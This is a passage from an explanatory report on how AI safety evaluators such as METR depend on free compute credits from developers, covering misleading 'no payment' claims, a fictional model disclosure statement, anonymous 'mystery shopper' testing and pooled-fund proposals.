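Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR more broadly that AI companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators. Of the main objections, this one about developers' power over evaluators comes closest to the problem with credits, because a developer can also withdraw credits.

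Anthropic's October agreement addressed part of this criticism by giving up the right to block METR's publications, but the company still decided what evidence the public could see in the November assessment. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence" to reach its own conclusions, and also that "we redacted a lot" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Both of his statements can be true, because METR could be free to reach its own conclusions without being free to publish all the evidence for them.

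#### Where credits came up

Free credits came up in this debate mainly as a qualification. Protos noted that METR claims to refuse money from AI labs although the labs supply it with substantial free tokens, and put this next to the $71 million in donations that METR had announced. With that much money, METR could pay for many of its own tokens, so it is choosing to accept free ones, at least for public models. METR might answer that its donors would rather fund researchers than send their money to AI companies.

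These objections call for different remedies. Buying all its tokens would not change METR's donors, its friendships or its need for Anthropic's permission to enter, and METR could replace every donor who has a stake in AI and still be using free tokens. The two claims have little to do with each other, so Bass's exaggeration is not grounds for dismissing the concern about credits, and METR's admission that it uses free tokens is not grounds for believing Bass.

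### How "no payment" can be true and still mislead

Many people who read that an evaluator took no payment from a company will conclude that the company did not bear the cost of the work. In the OpenAI investigation, the statement is true but that conclusion would be wrong. The statement is only about whether the investigators earned anything, and readers may want to know who paid for the investigation.

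The misunderstanding is more likely because such statements usually appear as evidence of independence. A reader takes the sentence as a sign that she can stop worrying about the company's influence, without studying the word "payment" as a lawyer would, and she may not read a footnote about $400,000 in credits.

The statement's meaning also changes when others repeat it. In October, the statement about compensation on METR's homepage covered only its risk assessments. In November, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, a news story by Chan and Huamani, said that METR "does not accept compensation for its work". That version covers everything METR does and is not quite true, because the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance. Few readers of the story would have compared it with the homepage.

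Chan and Huamani mentioned the access and tokens, and said that METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Protos and Infobae mentioned only testing, so their readers would think of the credits as test material. Both left out research and engineering, the uses that most resemble funding.

A vague acknowledgement can mislead as badly as a narrow denial. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts that Epoch AI first disclosed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath in a footnote thanking the company for its "support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not have learned about the money or the access to problems from the word "support", which could equally have meant a few free credits or some technical advice.

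## What should be disclosed, and who else could supply the compute?

An evaluator that accepts free credits should say so next to any claim that it took no payment. It should also state how much the credits were worth and whether the developer could withdraw them. Disclosure lets readers judge how much an evaluator depends on a developer, but it doesn't reduce the dependence. Donors, governments or a common fund could reduce it by paying for some of the computing, though only the developer can supply an unreleased model.

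### A model disclosure statement

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring potential conflicts of interest, but they do not specify its contents. For free credits, the statement would cover most of what a reader needs if it listed who provided the support, its type, its list value, the period it covers, its permitted uses, its share of the evaluator's computing and budget, any power the developer has to withdraw it, and any right the developer has to review or redact the report.

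Evaluators already publish some of these items. METR names the developers that give it credits and says what it uses the credits for, but doesn't disclose the amount, period or terms of withdrawal. Epoch AI lists its computing grant from Coefficient Giving in one line with the amount ($600,000), date (July 2026) and purpose ("compute budget"). Evaluators could add a similar line for a developer's credits with little work.

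The statement below is for an evaluator, Fernhill Evaluations, that has assessed a model from the developer Larch AI. Every name, term and figure in it is fictional.

| Item | Fernhill's statement (invented) |
|---|---|
| Giver | Larch AI, directly |
| Type of support | Free API credits for public models, higher rate limits, and three weeks' access to one unreleased model. No cash. |
| List value | $320,000 for 64 billion tokens at $5 per million. Without the credits, we estimate that we would have spent $200,000 to $260,000. We put no value on the access. |
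| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2026. An unused balance of $180,000 expired on the last day. |
| Permitted uses | Any research. We used $120,000 to test Larch's models, $160,000 for general research and software, and $40,000 to test a competitor's model. |
| Share of our resources | 50% of all the computing we used ($640,000 at list price) and 7% of our total resources, counting cash and support in kind ($4.4 million) |
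| Power to withdraw | Larch can end the credits on 30 days' notice and the access at any time, without giving a reason. |
| Review and redaction | Larch saw the draft ten working days before publication. It could remove confidential information but could not change our conclusions. It removed two passages, neither of which affected a conclusion. We softened one heading after its comments. |

Fernhill gives two percentages because either could mislead on its own. Losing the credits would halve its computing until it found more money, but a reader who saw only the 7% might think Fernhill could easily do without Larch. Seeing only the 50% might lead a reader to think the loss would close the organisation. AEF-1 already requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence, and these percentages would show how large that dependence is.

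The breakdown by use separates the $120,000 in test material from the $200,000 that supported Fernhill's wider work, including tests of Larch's competitor.

Few people will read all eight rows, so Fernhill should put a short version beside its claim about payment:

> Larch AI paid us nothing for this report. In 2026 it gave us free credits worth $320,000, which covered half of all the computing we used, and it could have withdrawn them on 30 days' notice.

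A journalist who quoted the first sentence would at least have seen the second.

The evaluator should write "none" for an item that does not apply and "withheld at the developer's request" for one that a contract prevents it from disclosing, so that readers can tell the two apart. The entry on review rights can be brief. METR (2026) wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report. It explained in one sentence that the companies could approve which non-public evidence it published but had no editorial control.

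### Objections to publishing amounts

Publishing the amount of credits could reveal confidential testing. If an evaluator publishes quarterly figures and one developer's credits jump from $20,000 to $300,000, a competitor might guess that the developer has a new model almost ready.

The evaluator could avoid this by publishing figures later or making them less precise. Readers couldn't tell from a yearly total when any single test took place, and a range would reveal even less. If Fernhill disclosed only that Larch's credits were worth $250,000 to $500,000, readers could still work out that they made up 6% to 11% of its resources. A range of "up to $1 million" would be too wide, because the credits could then be anything from a negligible share to a fifth of those resources.

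For tests of an unreleased model, the evaluator could withhold the figure until the model's release or for twelve months, whichever comes first. The twelve-month limit would prevent the developer from keeping the figure hidden indefinitely by never releasing the model. The evaluator should still disclose immediately that it received support and say when it will publish the figure. It should agree on these terms with the developer before the work starts, because the developer may be less willing to accept them after reading a critical draft.

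Another objection is that list prices overstate what credits are worth. The overstatement can be large for agent tests. In the earlier illustration, the discount for text the model had already processed cut the cost by almost 90%.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses each provider's own counts of cached input, reasoning and output tokens to report what its main index costs to run, according to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. If an evaluator published the same counts for the usage its free credits covered, readers could apply whatever prices they thought fair.

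A published cost can also be lower than what the evaluator spends. Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron said in a Latent Space interview, *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that the published cost of the company's index assumes a single run. The company repeats its tests and spends much more. An evaluator should therefore say whether its figure includes standard discounts, repeated tests and failed runs.

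Small evaluators may reasonably object to the paperwork, and exempting credits below a set amount would reduce it. Epoch AI's $70,000 threshold for listing donations would be too high for a very small evaluator, since $50,000 in credits might cover most of its computing.

### Ways to reduce dependence

Most of the options below deal with free credits for public models but not with access to unreleased ones.

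| Option | Who pays? | Who can withdraw it? | What does it cost? | Does it provide access to unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor grant for computing | The donor | The donor, usually at renewal | $600,000 in Epoch AI's case | No |
| Buying public-model usage at list price | The evaluator | The developer can close the account, but the evaluator keeps its unspent money | About $400,000 for an investigation like the Hugging Face one | No |
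| Anonymous account, as a check | The evaluator | The developer, if it blocks the account | About $3,000 to $22,000 in the example below | No |
| Public computing programme | Taxpayers | The government | Depends on the machines and the amount of testing | No |
| Guaranteed credits | The developer | Nobody during the term, except for listed reasons | The developer's marginal cost, plus legal costs | Only if the guarantee also covers access |
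| Voluntary pooled fund | AI companies, with help from donors | Any company can stop contributing | About $10 million to $50 million per large company, in a 2025 proposal | No |
| Compulsory pooled fund | AI companies, by law | Lawmakers, by changing the law | Fees based on workload; no proposed total | Through separate rules on access |

#### Donations and ordinary purchases

A donor grant is the simplest replacement for free credits. Coefficient Giving's $600,000 grant was 1.5 times the list value of the credits in the Hugging Face investigation, but only about 2% of the funding Epoch lists from that donor in 2026. An evaluator with such a grant can usually choose among developers or rent hardware.

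The donor can decline to renew the grant and may have interests of its own, as the argument over Good Ventures' Anthropic shares showed. But most donors probably care less about any one finding than the company being tested does.

An evaluator with money can buy access to public models as an ordinary customer, much as Consumer Reports buys the products it rates. Artificial Analysis began this way. Co-founder Micah Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the two founders paid for the early tests themselves and spent something like hundreds of dollars.

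Costs have since risen greatly. Artificial Analysis now tests many more models on harder tasks, and repeats the tests until it is 95% confident that its index is accurate to within about one point. The company says on its website that it has used more than 1 trillion tokens for evaluations. At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, they would cost $5 million, although many models are much cheaper.

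Free credits may also favour established evaluators. On the technology forum Hacker News, ofirpress wrote that developers usually provide credits only once a benchmark is popular. New evaluators then have to pay for their tests until they are well known. Grants for computing could help newcomers get started and make established evaluators less dependent on developers.

#### Anonymous accounts

Artificial Analysis checks whether developers treat its accounts differently, which they could do even if it paid for every token. It uses anonymous accounts, accounts with credits, and keys that companies supply for benchmarking. When its main tests use an account that the company could recognise, it also opens an anonymous one and compares the results.

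Hill-Smith calls this a "mystery shopper policy". Artificial Analysis registers the accounts outside its own web domain and uses them to test how capable a model is and how fast it runs. The company tells developers about the policy, and he said none had objected. Each developer also wants to be sure its competitors can't manipulate the results.

Artificial Analysis forbids companies to identify its traffic and treat it differently, for example by reserving hardware for it or supplying a different version of the model. If identical requests from two accounts produce materially different results, it investigates, and it may then remove the company from its rankings or publicly report the manipulation. Most safety evaluators could not threaten to remove a company, because they have no popular ranking.

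Anonymous accounts also have limits. Another commenter in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that a company could recognise a benchmark if the same requests arrived every day. A safety evaluator's questions about weapons or hacking may be even easier to spot, and a developer might block an unknown customer who asked them.

The anonymous test must also be large enough to reveal a difference. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of runs for ordinary customers, but the developer gives the evaluator's known account a more cautious version that misbehaves in only 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about this many runs on each account:

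7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 − 0.10)² ≈ 59

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for 5% significance and 80% power. At about $50 a run, as in the earlier illustration, the anonymous runs would cost about $3,000. If the two rates were 10% and 5%, the evaluator would need about 430 runs on each account, and the anonymous ones would cost about $22,000. The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so an evaluator that repeated a few tasks many times would need more runs.

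A small anonymous test can catch blatant special treatment cheaply, but detecting a subtle difference could cost nearly as much as the main evaluation. Anonymous testing also does not remove commercial ties. Artificial Analysis, for example, sells private benchmarking to AI companies, though nobody pays to appear in its public rankings.

#### Public computing

A government could give evaluators free time on publicly funded computers. This would work well for testing models that anyone can download, such as those from DeepSeek and Qwen. Evaluators could also run a downloadable model there to analyse their results, so they would not have to rely on the assessed company's model.

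An evaluator could not use public computers to run a model that its developer keeps on private servers. The government would have to pay for usage of such models or give evaluators money to buy it. Some evaluators already receive public money. METR, for example, thanks the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute as one of its supporters.

Public support can end when a government changes its priorities or budget. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Uma Kalkar and three colleagues, suggests that protection from political shifts and funding restrictions may be wise for the bodies that would designate evaluators. A multi-year allocation of computing time would give evaluators some of the same protection.

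#### Guaranteed credits

A developer could keep supplying free credits but give up the right to stop them because of a finding. The contract would fix the amount of credits, set a term that runs past the report's publication, and list the few acceptable reasons for ending the supply early, such as a security breach. A law could require the same terms.

Kalkar and colleagues describe a partial precedent in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees must agree before anyone can end a contract. But the board still relies on Meta for more money. Guaranteed credits would have the same weakness, because an evaluator that wanted a new contract might become more cautious as the old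 one neared its end.

Credits are also harder to protect than money in a trust, because they have no value unless the developer keeps running its models for the evaluator. If the developer broke the agreement, the evaluator could sue but might not win until long after its report was due. The developer could address this by depositing the credits' list value with a third party, which would pay the evaluator in cash if access stopped.

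#### A compulsory common fund

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a fund that AI companies would be legally required to pay into. The companies would pay in advance, according to how much work their models were likely to require. A fund administrator, with no companies or evaluators on its governing body, would choose and pay an evaluator for each assessment. As in the Gujarat audit experiment, the company under assessment would neither choose nor directly pay its evaluator.

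Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan. A committee would first reject plans that were technically inadequate, then compare the costs of the rest. A company could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not pick a more lenient one. The fund would pay in stages as the evaluator completed its work. It would not pay more for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

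The proposal models its fees on those of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies and collects compulsory fees from those companies. It also draws on American drug approval, where manufacturers have paid fees towards the regulator's reviews since 1992.

Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work. Such a reserve could have paid for the tokens in the Hugging Face investigation, so the investigators would not have needed free credits from OpenAI.

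Evaluators could include the cost of tokens in their bids. But if the fund then bought $400,000 in tokens from the company under assessment, that company would set the price and get some of its own fee back as profit. The law could instead require developers to supply tokens to the fund at cost. At the hypothetical 60% profit margin used earlier, the fund would pay $160,000 for the same tokens.

The paper proposes separate rules for access. Before testing, an evaluator would list the information it needed, and an oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate. A company that objected would have to suggest an alternative. If the two sides could not agree, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. An evaluator that still lacked enough evidence to reach a conclusion could report that, which would make withholding evidence less useful to the company.

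This is the only option here that would deal with both money and access without relying on a developer's consent. It is also the least ready, because legislators would have to create the fund and many of the bodies that would run the system do not exist yet. Some organisations that helped write the paper, including the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, may have an interest in the outcome, because the proposed fund would pay for training and research on evaluation methods.

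#### The voluntary alternative

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also proposes a common fund to select and pay evaluators, but the fund would be voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring together its founding members and supply the first money, and philanthropists could add more.

Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimated that each of the top companies would contribute between $10 million and $50 million, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Even $10 million would buy the tokens for 25 investigations the size of the Hugging Face one. The contributions would grow with spending, so a company that spent $200 billion would contribute $100 million. But a developer that rented its data centres instead of building them might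 contribute little.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund and seek the views of industry and civil society. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on requests for bids, but not help govern the fund or vote on awards. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate evaluators after a set period with the same company to keep them from becoming dependent on it. They would give evaluators a protected way to report interference. They say evaluators must have enough access, but a voluntary fund could not force a developer to grant it.

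A voluntary fund could start sooner because it would not require legislation. Its main weakness is that a company could stop contributing after a report it disliked. The loss would affect every evaluator the fund supported, so the company would have less power to punish a particular one than it has with free credits. But if several large companies left at once, the whole fund could fail.
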